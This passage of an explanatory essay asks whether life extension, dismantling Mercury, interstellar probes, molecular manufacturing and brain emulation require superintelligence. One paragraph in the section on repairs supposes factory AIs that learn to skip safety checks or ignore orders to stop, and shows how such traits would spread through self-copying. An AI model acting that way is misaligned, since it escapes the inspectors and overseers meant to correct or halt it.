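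The point about data is weaker than it looks, because AI would not have to learn biology the way language models learned language, from a huge stock of existing examples. An AI workforce that lacked data would design experiments to get it, as biologists do. Researchers can also collect large datasets with consent. For example, half a million British volunteers have given blood samples and health records to the research project UK Biobank.

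The wait for feedback is harder to avoid, because the most direct test of a life-extending treatment is to see how long the treated animals live.

| Species | Typical lifespan | Full-lifespan experiments that fit one after another into ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 3 weeks | About 170 |
| Fruit fly | 10 weeks | About 50 |
| Mouse | 2.5 to 3 years | 3 or 4 |
| Human | 80 years | None |

Aging experiments finish fastest in the animals least like people. Researchers can save time by starting with old animals and running thousands of experiments in parallel, but they still have to wait for the animals to age.

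If the sceptics are right, though, the claim that life extension requires superintelligence is also weaker. A superintelligence and an AI workforce would both spend most of their time waiting for the same mouse experiments to finish. The superintelligence would finish sooner only if it needed fewer rounds of experiments or found a substitute for them.

### Could better models of the body replace trials?

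The obvious substitute is a computer model that can predict what a treatment will do. One such model would simulate the body atom by atom from the laws of physics. Atoms in a molecule vibrate so fast that the simulation would have to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Simulating ten years would take about 3 × 10²³ steps, and a human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Even with only one calculation per atom per step, a computer doing 10¹⁸ calculations a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers of the mid-2020s, would take about 7 × 10²⁵ years. Any usable model must therefore leave out nearly all the detail.

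Scientific models normally leave out detail, as weather models do when they don't track individual air molecules. But the modeller has to know which details are safe to ignore, and in biology even a single changed letter in a gene can matter. The only way to find out which details can be ignored is to compare the model with real bodies.

Researchers can also use living models, such as human cells grown on small chips that imitate an organ, or tissue from people who have donated their bodies. An AI workforce could run vast numbers of these experiments and get results in days. But a chip that imitates one organ will miss effects that arise between organs, such as when the liver turns a harmless drug into a poisonous one.

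A third substitute is a *biomarker*, a measurement that predicts how long someone will live. If a blood test could show within months that a treatment had made people biologically younger, researchers could evaluate it without waiting for them to die. Batin and colleagues point out that grey hair is a sign of age, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. A useful biomarker therefore has to be connected to the causes of death, as blood pressure is.

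Experts have wrongly assumed before that improving a warning sign would help patients live longer. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial then found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die than patients who took a placebo.

Models and biomarkers can still save a lot of time by reducing the number of trials. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 possible treatments work, and that a model recommends 9 of those 10 along with 99 of the 990 that don't. Doctors would then have to test 108 treatments instead of 1,000. Only 9 of the 108 would work, so doctors would still need the trials before prescribing any of them. For nine out of ten recommended treatments to work, the model could recommend only about one in a thousand of the useless ones.

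A superintelligence might build a much better model than experts could, perhaps from data that already exist. People would still have no good reason to trust the model's long-term predictions until some of those predictions had come true. Similar treatments could then go faster, because doctors would accept the model's predictions in place of a long trial, as they already accept lower blood pressure as evidence that a new drug protects the heart.

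Part of the delay is also a choice about how much safety data to require. A healthy 30-year-old should want decades of it before taking an anti-ageing drug, but a 90-year-old with a year to live might reasonably accept one that nobody has tested for longer than a few months. Such volunteers could benefit early and would provide some of the missing data.

### Where treatment stands in 2026

The most ambitious treatment now in human trials is *partial reprogramming*, which tries to make old cells behave like young ones. It builds on Shinya Yamanaka's discovery that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one, which can then become any cell in the body. A full reset in a living patient would make cells lose their specialised functions and might cause tumours. Partial reprogramming uses fewer genes for a shorter time, aiming to restore youthful function without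 changing the cell's type.

The American company Life Biosciences is testing a treatment of this kind, called ER-100, on people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors inject one eye with a harmless virus that delivers three of Yamanaka's genes, leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer. According to Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People with Glaucoma*, patients then take an antibiotic for eight weeks, which switches the genes on. When they stop taking it, the genes should switch off.

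The first results came on October 8, 2026, four months after the company Life Biosciences (2026) announced its first patient. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reported that the treatment appeared safe in the first three patients and two showed early signs of better vision. An independent safety board has since allowed the company to triple the dose, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026).

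Three patients is a very small sample, and people often do better on vision tests simply because they have practised. It is too early to know whether any improvement lasts or whether tumours will appear. The evidence from animals is more impressive but incomplete. *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026), on the Chinese website 虎嗅网, reports that in a 2020 experiment on old mice, the three genes doubled the number of surviving nerve cells and increased regeneration fivefold. Life Biosciences (2024) also announced good results in monkeys, but critics complained that no peer-reviewed paper on monkeys had appeared before the human trial began.

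Even complete success would achieve only the first goal, since it would cure one disease in one organ. The 中国科学报 newspaper article *全球首例！细胞“年轻化”疗法启动人体试验用重编程治疗青光眼* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist as saying that it is too early to try to rejuvenate the whole body. In the same article, Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing, warned of a large risk of severe side effects and said the eye was a sensible place to start because mistakes there are unlikely to kill. The eye specialist Pete Williams added that a good result would not show whether the treated cells had become younger.

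The trial also requires doctors to wait 28 days after the first patient receives each new dose, and the safety board to review the data, before anyone else can receive that dose. A superintelligence could design a better virus or choose a better dose, but it could not shorten the time needed to observe what happens in an eye over a month.

AI has had more influence on ordinary drugs than on treatments for ageing. One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs is rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. AI systems proposed both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20.

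Up to the end of 2023, between 80 and 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs passed first-phase trials, which mainly test safety. That is better than the industry's usual rate. Only ten of the drugs had reached second-phase trials, which test whether a drug works, and about 40 percent of those passed, which is close to normal. These drugs came from much weaker AI than that of 2026, but the results fit the idea that designing a safe molecule is easier than knowing which process in the body to change, which researchers learn mostly from experiments.

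Progress in extending the lives of animals has been modest. Batin and colleagues reported that most life-extending drugs lengthen the life of a mouse by 10 to 15 percent, and guessed that such drugs might add about 5 percent in people, or four years to a life of 80. Combinations do better. In 2025 researchers found that giving mice the cancer drugs rapamycin and trametinib together lengthened their lives by around 30 percent.

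If each drug added 5 percent to human lifespan and the effects multiplied, it would take 15 drugs to double it. A workforce could conceivably develop that many in fifty years, but doing so in ten would be much harder. The estimate also assumes that the fifteenth drug works as well as the first, while experience with combinations suggests that many would overlap or interfere.

### Ten years, fifty years or no deadline

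Whether each goal requires superintelligence depends on the deadline and on how many experiments have to run in sequence. Suppose escape velocity takes a series of five-year human trials, and a superintelligence would need two trials while a workforce would need four. The workforce would then take at least twenty years, so reaching escape velocity within ten years would require superintelligence. With a fifty-year deadline, superintelligence would help but wouldn't be necessary. Nobody knows the true numbers, but the evidence supports some rough judgements.

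| Goal | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing particular diseases | Benefits, for many diseases | Benefits | Benefits |
| Slowing ageing | Probably benefits | Benefits | Benefits |
| Escape velocity | May require superintelligence | Probably benefits | Benefits |
| Removing ageing as a cause of death | May be impossible for any intelligence | Uncertain | Probably benefits |

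If Amodei is even half right, ten years is enough for an AI workforce to cure many diseases. It is probably also enough to find drugs that slow ageing somewhat, since simple drugs already do so in mice. Reaching escape velocity in that time would be harder, because it would take several strong treatments in quick succession, with little room for failed trials. Running fewer and better-chosen experiments would help most here, so a superintelligence might succeed where a workforce could not. It is just as possible that both would fail, because ten years allows only two or three rounds of human trials.

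Nobody could also confirm within ten years that a treatment had removed ageing as a cause of death. Even if one worked perfectly in 2036, doctors would still have to watch people reach 120 in good health before they could be sure.

A workforce seems able to reach longevity escape velocity within fifty years, unless the later repairs prove far harder than the early ones. Even if Amodei's forecast were too optimistic by a factor of five, the workforce would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 25 to 50 years. Fifty years also leaves time for about ten five-year trials in sequence and thousands in parallel.

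With no deadline, life extension would require superintelligence only if human experts could never solve some part of ageing, however many of them worked on it and for however long. The ageing brain is the most likely obstacle. But experts could keep testing treatments on animals and learning from the results, and nobody has identified a problem that this would not eventually solve.

For an individual, the deadline is their own life expectancy. An American who is 80 in 2026 can expect to live about nine more years, and a 20-year-old about sixty. The 20-year-old can probably wait for an AI workforce to finish its trials, but the 80-year-old may need a superintelligence, and even that might come too late.

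## Does taking apart planets and settling space require superintelligence?

Some of the largest projects people have proposed would turn whole moons or planets into things like solar collectors, factories, computers or spacecraft. These projects seem to require superintelligence mainly because they are so big. Mercury, the usual candidate, has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. The world makes about two billion tonnes of steel a year, and at that rate it would take more than 160 billion years to process that much material.

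The size of the project matters much less if machines can build more machines. The work also has no natural deadline, because Mercury will still be there in a million years, whereas people hoping for a treatment for ageing can't wait indefinitely.

### A plan for Mercury

The best-known plan is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). To learn how easily aliens could have reached our galaxy, Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how people might reach others. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task anyone can do, including building new factories. They expect self-copying machines and AI within "the next few millennia", so their timetable starts only once the technology exists.

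The plan begins with a *Dyson swarm*, an enormous number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Each collector can be thin and weak because no large forces act on it. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun, at Mercury's distance, with the equivalent of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

To take Mercury apart, machines would have to lift all of it against its own gravity. That takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, the planet's gravitational binding energy. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts and would need almost three billion years to supply so much. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so its whole output would supply it in

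1.8 × 10³⁰ / 3.8 × 10²⁶ ≈ 4,700 seconds, or 79 minutes.

The difficulty is collecting that output. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy, and that a tenth of that energy goes into launching material, at about 9 million joules per kilogram. Half the material becomes new collectors, which takes five years. On these figures, the first square kilometre launches about a million tonnes a year, enough for roughly 134 square kilometres of new collectors. Those collectors power more launches, which supply material for still more collectors. They calculate that the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

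They think a major government could probably set up a small mining operation of this kind with today's technology, at great expense. Their version has to run without people, but their assumptions don't require more intelligence than a good engineer has.

### NASA's lunar factory

In 1979, a NASA working group studied how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. According to Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the group estimated that this would take 6,000 years with ordinary machines, but less than 20 with machines that also built copies of themselves.

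A ten-week study the next year produced a design, which *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents in full. Rockets would land a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring in soil, and chemical plants would extract metals and other materials from it. Other machines would cast and cut parts, make computer chips and assemble everything into new equipment under a roof of solar cells. The seed would need 1.7 megawatts of power and cover a disc 120 metres across.

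The team assumed that the factory would take a year to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle explain that the team chose this figure partly because earlier studies had used similar ones, so it isn't a prediction based on the speed of each machine. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) described a 37-ton installation whose workshop could copy the main equipment in only 90 days.

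Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said in 1979 that engineers could develop a self-copying machine in "a decade or so". He was clearly wrong, since nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself from raw materials. But his successors didn't fund the work and hardly anyone tried to do it, so the failed forecast is weak evidence of how hard the task is.

### Fifty-eight doublings

If a 1,000-tonne factory and all its copies keep doubling their total mass, the number of doublings needed to use up Mercury is

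log₂(3.3 × 10²³ / 10⁶) ≈ 58.

That takes 58 years at one doubling a year and less than five at one a month. The size of the seed matters far less than the doubling time, because a million-tonne seed, a thousand times heavier, would save only ten doublings. This helps an AI workforce, since engineers who can't design a compact seed can send a large one instead.

The best recent estimates of doubling times concern industry on Earth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and figures on the equipment each one needs. He found that the economy could double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. He assumed no new technology and no superintelligence.

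An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. At today's costs, one that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, from Binder's longer series, explains that growth would also start slowly, because today's factories make too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time.

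Production designed for robots could grow faster. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months using current or past methods. Robots don't need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. It also makes sense to build cheap machines that wear out quickly, since a machine that lasts 30 years will spend most of its life as a tiny part of a far larger economy. Some methods from 1947 would allow faster growth than modern ones because they used more workers and less machinery. An engineer commenting on the post estimated that making all the equipment five times smaller would give a doubling time of five weeks. Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for doubling every week.

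| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time for 58 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | NASA's assumption; Binder's main estimate | 58 years |
| 4 to 8 months | *The AI industrial explosion part 3* | 19 to 39 years |
| 90 days | Space Studies Institute | 14 years |
| 5 weeks | The engineer's comment | 5.6 years |
| 1 week | Forethought | 13 months |

The estimates for Earth may be far too optimistic for Mercury, which has no air, almost no water and no existing suppliers. But industry couldn't double 58 times on Earth. If its energy use doubled along with its output and the energy didn't come from sunlight, then after about 13 doublings it would release as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun.

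### How much of this can robots do now?

Binder thinks robots are limited by control rather than hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them. By August 2026 robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and the Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

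Remote manipulators are good evidence that simple hands can do skilled work, but they had people nearby to repair them. It has also been easier to remove most workers from factories than to remove all of them. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a Japanese plant, about to open, that still needed 100 supervisors even though its robots would build other robots "virtually without human intervention".

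Computer chips could also slow growth. One reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* doubted that anyone could double the production of advanced chips every year. The author replied that chips are a small share of the equipment such an economy needs, so it could afford to build many more chip factories than it would otherwise need. This reply addresses the cost of expanding production better than the skill required, because only one company makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Another reader suggested that simpler chips might be easy to produce in much larger numbers.

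In the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), Binder argues that AI that can do the work people do would be enough to make industry double every year or two. Someone who reposted the interview thought Binder had shown that such growth is possible but not how likely it is, though whether the task requires superintelligence depends mostly on whether it is possible.

### What limits the doubling time?

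Delays matter more than one might expect. Suppose each unit of equipment produces *k* units of new equipment a year, but every new unit takes *L* years to start working. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *k* × e^(−*gL*),

and the doubling time is 0.69/*g* years. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for Mercury correspond to *k* = 134 and *L* = 5.

| Change to the Mercury plan | Doubling time |
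|---|---|
| None | 8.5 months |
| Ten times as much collector area for the same energy | 6 months |
| New collectors ready in one year instead of five | 2.3 months |

A design that made the collectors ten times lighter would therefore help less than getting them into place sooner. Better planning can also shorten delays, but *The AI industrial explosion part 3* lists some that planning can't remove, such as the time concrete takes to set. A superintelligence would have to find processes that avoid such steps or make them faster.

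Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling only as a worry about the planet's core, but their energy figures suggest a bigger cooling problem. Since only a tenth of the energy goes into launching material, the whole job uses about 1.8 × 10³¹ joules. If the rest turned into heat on Mercury during the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 °C to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. At 700 °C, the surface would need more than 100,000 years to radiate the same heat. Refining the material in orbit, where radiators can spread over a huge area, would avoid most of this heating, and the launched material could carry away some of the remaining heat. Neither idea is beyond a human engineer, but a workforce would have to solve many such problems, and each solution might slow the growth.

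Materials could also limit growth. A factory that needs a rare element can grow only as fast as its miners find that element. NASA's team dealt with this by designing machines that did without many of the more exotic elements.

### Copying without understanding

Living things show that a system doesn't need intelligence to copy itself. According to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025), the fastest bacteria can double in about 500 seconds. Armstrong and Sandberg describe an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns.

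The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could do the same. His machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together. When the new machine is complete, the old one gives it a copy of the tape and switches it on. Freitas and Gilbreath stress that the machine does all this "without really understanding what it is doing".

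Von Neumann's machine also uses its tape twice. It first follows the tape as instructions and then copies it as it is, much as a cell both reads and copies its DNA. This avoids an old objection to self-copying machines, that a machine's complete description of itself seems to need a description of the description, and so on forever.

But bacteria are a better example of copying than of converting planets. If a single bacterium and its descendants doubled every 500 seconds, they would outweigh Mercury in 18 hours. In practice, bacteria soon run out of food, and some in harsh environments take centuries to double. After almost four billion years, living things make up less than a billionth of the Earth's mass. Evolution favored growth in places where life already existed, which did not lead to building mirrors in orbit. Somebody has to design the first factory, even if its copies need no understanding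 to build more.

### A factory that makes every part

Von Neumann's machine used ready-made parts, but a factory on Mercury has to make its own parts and the machines that make them, which engineers call *closure*. Earlier designs for space factories made at most 90 to 96 percent of their own mass and imported the rest. That works for a small base but not for a planet. Four percent of Mercury's mass is almost a fifth of the Moon's, and even one part in a million is 330 trillion tonnes.

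Closing the gaps can create new ones. If a factory can't make ball bearings, it needs a bearing machine, which may contain other parts the factory can't make. Suppose each machine that engineers add requires *x* further machines on average. The total for each original gap is then

1 + *x* + *x*² + … = 1/(1 − *x*)

machines. For *x* = 0.5 that is two machines, and for *x* = 0.9 it is ten. If *x* is 1 or more, the list never ends.

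Engineers can lower *x* by choosing methods that are easy to copy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a later lunar factory that makes its parts by casting, because castings can be used to make new moulds. A factory that shaped parts with lasers would also have to build lasers. The chip plant in NASA's design weighed 7 tons, but chips weigh little, so they could come from Earth at first. If chips made up a ten-thousandth of the factory's mass, it could grow from 1,000 tonnes to a million with about 100 tonnes of imported chips. If the factory doubled every year, this growth would take ten years, giving engineers time to learn how to make chips on site.

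This kind of work suits an AI workforce. Different teams can work on different machines, and a list of parts shows what is missing. Engineers can test the result by building a factory on Earth, cutting off its supplies and seeing which parts it can't make. They can then repeat the test on the Moon. Earth's industry as a whole already makes all its own parts, so closure is possible, though not yet with a factory small enough to fit into a few rockets. A superintelligence might make the task easier by designing a much smaller or faster factory, but the task is possible without one.

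### Repairs and copying errors

Breakdowns slow the growth even if the design is complete. Suppose a group of factories would double every year if none failed. If each factory lasts two years on average, the group takes about 3.6 years to double, and 58 doublings take about 208 years. If the average lifetime is less than about 17 months, the group shrinks.

Signals take between about 4 and 12 minutes to travel from Earth to Mercury, which is too long for someone on Earth to guide a robot's hands. The AI doing repairs would have to be on Mercury, where an AI workforce could operate. The main weakness of this approach is that identical factories share the same flaws. If a bearing wears out after three years, every factory of that age would stop at about the same time, so testing several designs side by side would be safer than copying the fastest one.

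Errors in the blueprints are easy to control. A computer can calculate a short code from a file and later use it to check whether the file has changed. With a 256-bit code, a randomly damaged file would pass about once in 10⁷⁷ checks, whereas converting Mercury would take only about 3 × 10¹⁷ factories of 1,000 tonnes. Errors in measuring tools can also accumulate. If each generation of factories copied its measuring rods from the last and made them 0.01 percent too long, the rods would be about 0.6 percent too long after 58 generations. The factories could prevent this by checking the rods against the wavelength of light from a known gas, which is the same everywhere.

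Changes in behaviour could be more serious. If one factory's AI learned to skip safety checks, and its factories doubled in number every 11 months instead of every 12, after 58 years they would outnumber the descendants of an ordinary factory by about 39 to 1. Any change that speeds up copying tends to spread like this, including a tendency to ignore orders to stop. An expert-level workforce could have inspectors compare each AI with the approved version before letting a new factory start. But it would also have to keep the inspectors from changing, which is part of the harder problem of making AI reliable.

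### Settling other stars

Armstrong and Sandberg next describe using the swarm's energy to launch self-copying probes. Each probe would land on an asteroid or planet, build more machines and send out probes of its own.

Most of the calculations in "Eternity in Six Hours" assume a replicator of only 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, a figure based on comparison with seeds. Machines that copy themselves molecule by molecule might be even smaller. The replicator needs a rocket to slow down on arrival, which brings the whole probe to 15 tonnes if the rocket uses nuclear fusion and the probe travels at 80 percent of the speed of light. About 760 million galaxies are within reach at that speed. Sending two probes to each, in case one hits a grain of dust, would take six hours of the Sun's energy output.

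If the replicator weighed 500 tons, like one that Freitas designed in 1980 with conservative technology, the same launches would take 11,400 years, or only about four minutes of the Sun's output for each probe. An AI workforce that never managed to build a small replicator could therefore still settle other stars by using more energy.

The length of the journey is more of a problem. A probe would reach the nearest star beyond the Sun in about five years, and engineers could test its parts for that long before launch. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, and nobody can test a machine for millions of years. A superintelligence might be better at predicting which materials would last. But a workforce could send many different designs, try again if a probe failed, and learn from journeys between nearby stars before attempting longer ones.

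Settlers around different stars would also find it hard to act together. A speaker on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, said that our descendants will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, and suggested deciding beforehand on some things that should be true for all of them. Greater intelligence can't make messages travel faster, but a superintelligence might be better at predicting what its distant copies would do or at writing rules that still made sense after thousands of years. Settlers can build homes and factories without this kind of agreement, and need it only to keep common laws or avoid wars.

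### Eventually, within decades or before a rival

With no deadline, taking Mercury apart and settling nearby stars probably don't require superintelligence. The energy is available, living things already copy themselves, and engineers can test and improve the machines in stages. The main uncertainty is whether experts could build a complete factory that keeps working without people, but nothing we know suggests they couldn't with unlimited time.

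Deadlines of decades are harder to judge. If a workforce spent ten years developing its first factory, taking Mercury apart within 50 years would require a doubling time of about eight months. That is at the slow end of the range in *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, but those estimates rely on the Earth's ready supply of air, water and ore. Finishing within 20 years would require doubling every two months. A superintelligence might manage that by finding faster processes, so the 20-year deadline may require one. That deadline may also be impossible for any intelligence to meet, if cooling or the time needed to build each factory makes doubling slower.

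An AI workforce could do the whole job alone, but getting there first can require superintelligence if a rival has one and its industry grows faster. If two sides double their industry every year and one has a two-year lead, the leader will always have four times as much as the other. If they both mined Mercury until nothing remained, the leader would end up with about 80 percent of it. But a rival that doubled its industry every six months would catch up in two years, and one that doubled every 11 months would catch up in 22 years.

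Over very long distances, a faster probe can matter more than an early start. A probe travelling to a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away at 81 percent of the speed of light would overtake one travelling at 80 percent, even if it left 38,000 years later. On a journey to the nearest star, it would have to leave within about 24 days of the slower probe to arrive first. Once somebody has launched probes at 99 percent of the speed of light, though, better thinking could add little speed, and even a beam of light sent more than about 25,000 years later would reach that galaxy after those probes.

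## Do molecular manufacturing and mind uploading require superintelligence?

Molecular manufacturing would build objects by joining molecules in chosen positions. Mind uploading would copy a person's mind into a computer. People often say that only a superintelligence could deliver either one. Both are also means to other goals. Yudkowsky's chip-melting machines would need molecular manufacturing. Mind uploading might let people outlive their bodies or, as *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes, provide human-like overseers for AI.

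### Drexler and Smalley

Chemists usually mix enormous numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed using tiny machines to hold reactive molecules and bring them together, so that they would join only where the designer wanted. He called these machines *assemblers*. If assemblers could build more assemblers, they would multiply as the much larger self-copying factories would.

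Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought this was impossible. He argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. In the 2003 exchange of letters published as *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler replied that ribosomes, which build proteins one unit at a time in living cells, don't need such fingers, and neither do assemblers. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, reported that Smalley then accepted that assemblers could use something like enzymes or ribosomes.

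Smalley conceded less than this suggests. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which rules out many of the hard materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler answered that his machines would work dry, and Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together doesn't determine how they react. Living cells prove only that soft, wet molecular machines can exist. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate Drexler's kind of manufacturing might become.

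### What chemists have built since

Chemists have made some of the components that molecular manufacturing would need. Three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making molecules with moving parts, including a motor that turns in one direction. Other researchers fold DNA into planned shapes or design proteins that don't exist in nature.

In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a molecule that moves along a track, picks up building blocks in order and joins them together. This molecule is closer to what Drexler had in mind, but it linked only a few blocks and took about 12 hours to add each one. A ribosome can add 20 a second, about 860,000 times faster.

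Physicists have also been able to move single atoms with the tip of a microscope since 1989. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a tip that placed one per second would take more than a million billion years to build it. Useful manufacturing would therefore need vast numbers of machines working at once. Nobody has built even one general-purpose assembler, but, as with self-copying factories, few people have tried.

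### Two identical strawberries

Yudkowsky's example of a task for a very powerful AI is to put two strawberries, identical down to the cells but not the molecules, on a plate and then do nothing else. He uses it mainly to ask whether people could control such an AI, since a badly directed one might go on to do other things. The example also shows that one short request can combine easy and hard work.

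Matching the genes is easy, because gardeners already clone strawberry plants from their runners. But growth is partly random, so two berries from the same clone have different cells in different places. If the average cell is 50 micrometres across, a berry of 20 cubic centimetres contains about 160 million of them. A machine that placed one cell per second would take five years, and the berry would rot long before then. Finishing in an hour would take about 44,000 placements a second, which is slower than the rate at which inkjet printers place droplets.

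Keeping the cells alive and making them into a fruit is harder. Plant cells have stiff walls that hold them to their neighbours, and the first cells would have to survive until the last ones arrived. Checking the result is also difficult, because the obvious way to examine every cell is to slice up the berry. A workforce could practise on thousands of pairs and slice some of them to test its method. It might not need a superintelligence if it had decades to practise, but it probably would if the first pair had to be right.

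Matching the molecules as well would be hopeless for anyone, since molecules in a watery cell never stay still.

### Getting the design right the first time

The argument about molecular manufacturing depends mostly on the same condition. Yudkowsky points out that developers can train an AI on millions of cheap attempts at a game, but not on millions of failed attempts to build molecular machines. He concludes that the AI would have to work out most of how to build them by reasoning.

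Suppose a machine works only if all its parts work, and the designer can't test any of them beforehand.

| Chance that each part works | Machine with 100 parts works | Machine with 1,000 parts works |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | Practically never |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Human experts are nowhere near 99.9 percent reliable with new kinds of molecule, so building a complex machine without tests may well require superintelligence.

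The result is very different if designers can test the parts separately and redesign the failures. Even if each part has only a 50 percent chance of working, 1,000 parts then take about 2,000 tests in 11 rounds, or less than three months at a week per round. Real parts would also fail in combination, which would add many more rounds. But chemists can often see within a day whether a reaction worked, whereas researchers who study ageing in mice wait years for results.

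AlphaFold is the best evidence that thinking can replace experiments. It routinely predicts the shapes of proteins, which people once doubted even a superintelligence could do without absurd amounts of computing. But it made new experiments unnecessary by learning from old ones, in which biologists had measured more than 100,000 shapes over about fifty years. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on modelling brains, calls that large, standardised collection the decisive ingredient. No such collection exists for dry molecular machines.

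Biologists must explain whatever proteins evolution produced, but engineers have the advantage of being able to choose parts whose behaviour is easy to calculate, as bridge builders choose standard beams. A superintelligence might use this freedom so well that it needed very few tests, though nobody has shown this. Even a perfect design would need tools that could build the first machine.

If Drexler's kind of manufacturing is possible, a workforce with good laboratories could probably develop it in a few decades, but developing it within a year may require superintelligence.

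### How to copy a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the best-known plan for mind uploading. They distinguish a simulation, which only mimics what a brain does, from an *emulation*, which also reproduces the causes inside it. Making an emulation takes three steps:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them in enough detail to show every connection. This destroys the brain.
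2. Interpretation. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the *synapses* (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other) and estimates how each one behaves.
3. Simulation. A computer runs the resulting model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that uploading a mind requires little understanding of how the whole brain produces thought. It does require knowing the brain's parts and the rules by which each affects its neighbours. A careful scribe can similarly copy a book in a language he can't read, as long as he can tell the letters apart.

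The plan also assumes that below some level, finer detail stops mattering. At a 2007 workshop, most experts placed that level somewhere between the firing of single neurons and the chemistry inside them. They thought a scan would have to distinguish blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A human brain contains about 10²¹ such blocks.

### From a fly to a human

The largest complete wiring map so far is of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it in *A connectomics milestone* in September 2026, after a decade of work. Most of the other figures below come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

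| Animal | Neurons | Most complete wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times over |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking unfinished |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord, with 125 million connections |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

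A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the fly's. The record for the largest nervous system mapped rose from 302 neurons in 1986 to 166,000 in 2026, doubling every 4.4 years on average. At that pace, mapping a human brain would take another 83 years. At the pace since 2020, with the record doubling about every 2.2 years, it would take about 42.

More money and machines would get much of the remaining work done. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) cites an estimate for one mouse brain of $300 million for imaging, about $800 million for computer reconstruction, and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the computer's mistakes. Payne's organisation, E11 Bio, hopes to cut the total cost a hundredfold by making each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which would identify it like a barcode. That requires putting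 new genes into living brain cells, so it would be harder to use on people.

Correcting mistakes is ideal work for an AI workforce because many copies could start on different neurons without consulting each other. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 150 million working years, or about 15 years for a million AI copies working at ten times human speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software already makes about a tenth as many of the key errors, so the work should take much less time than this.

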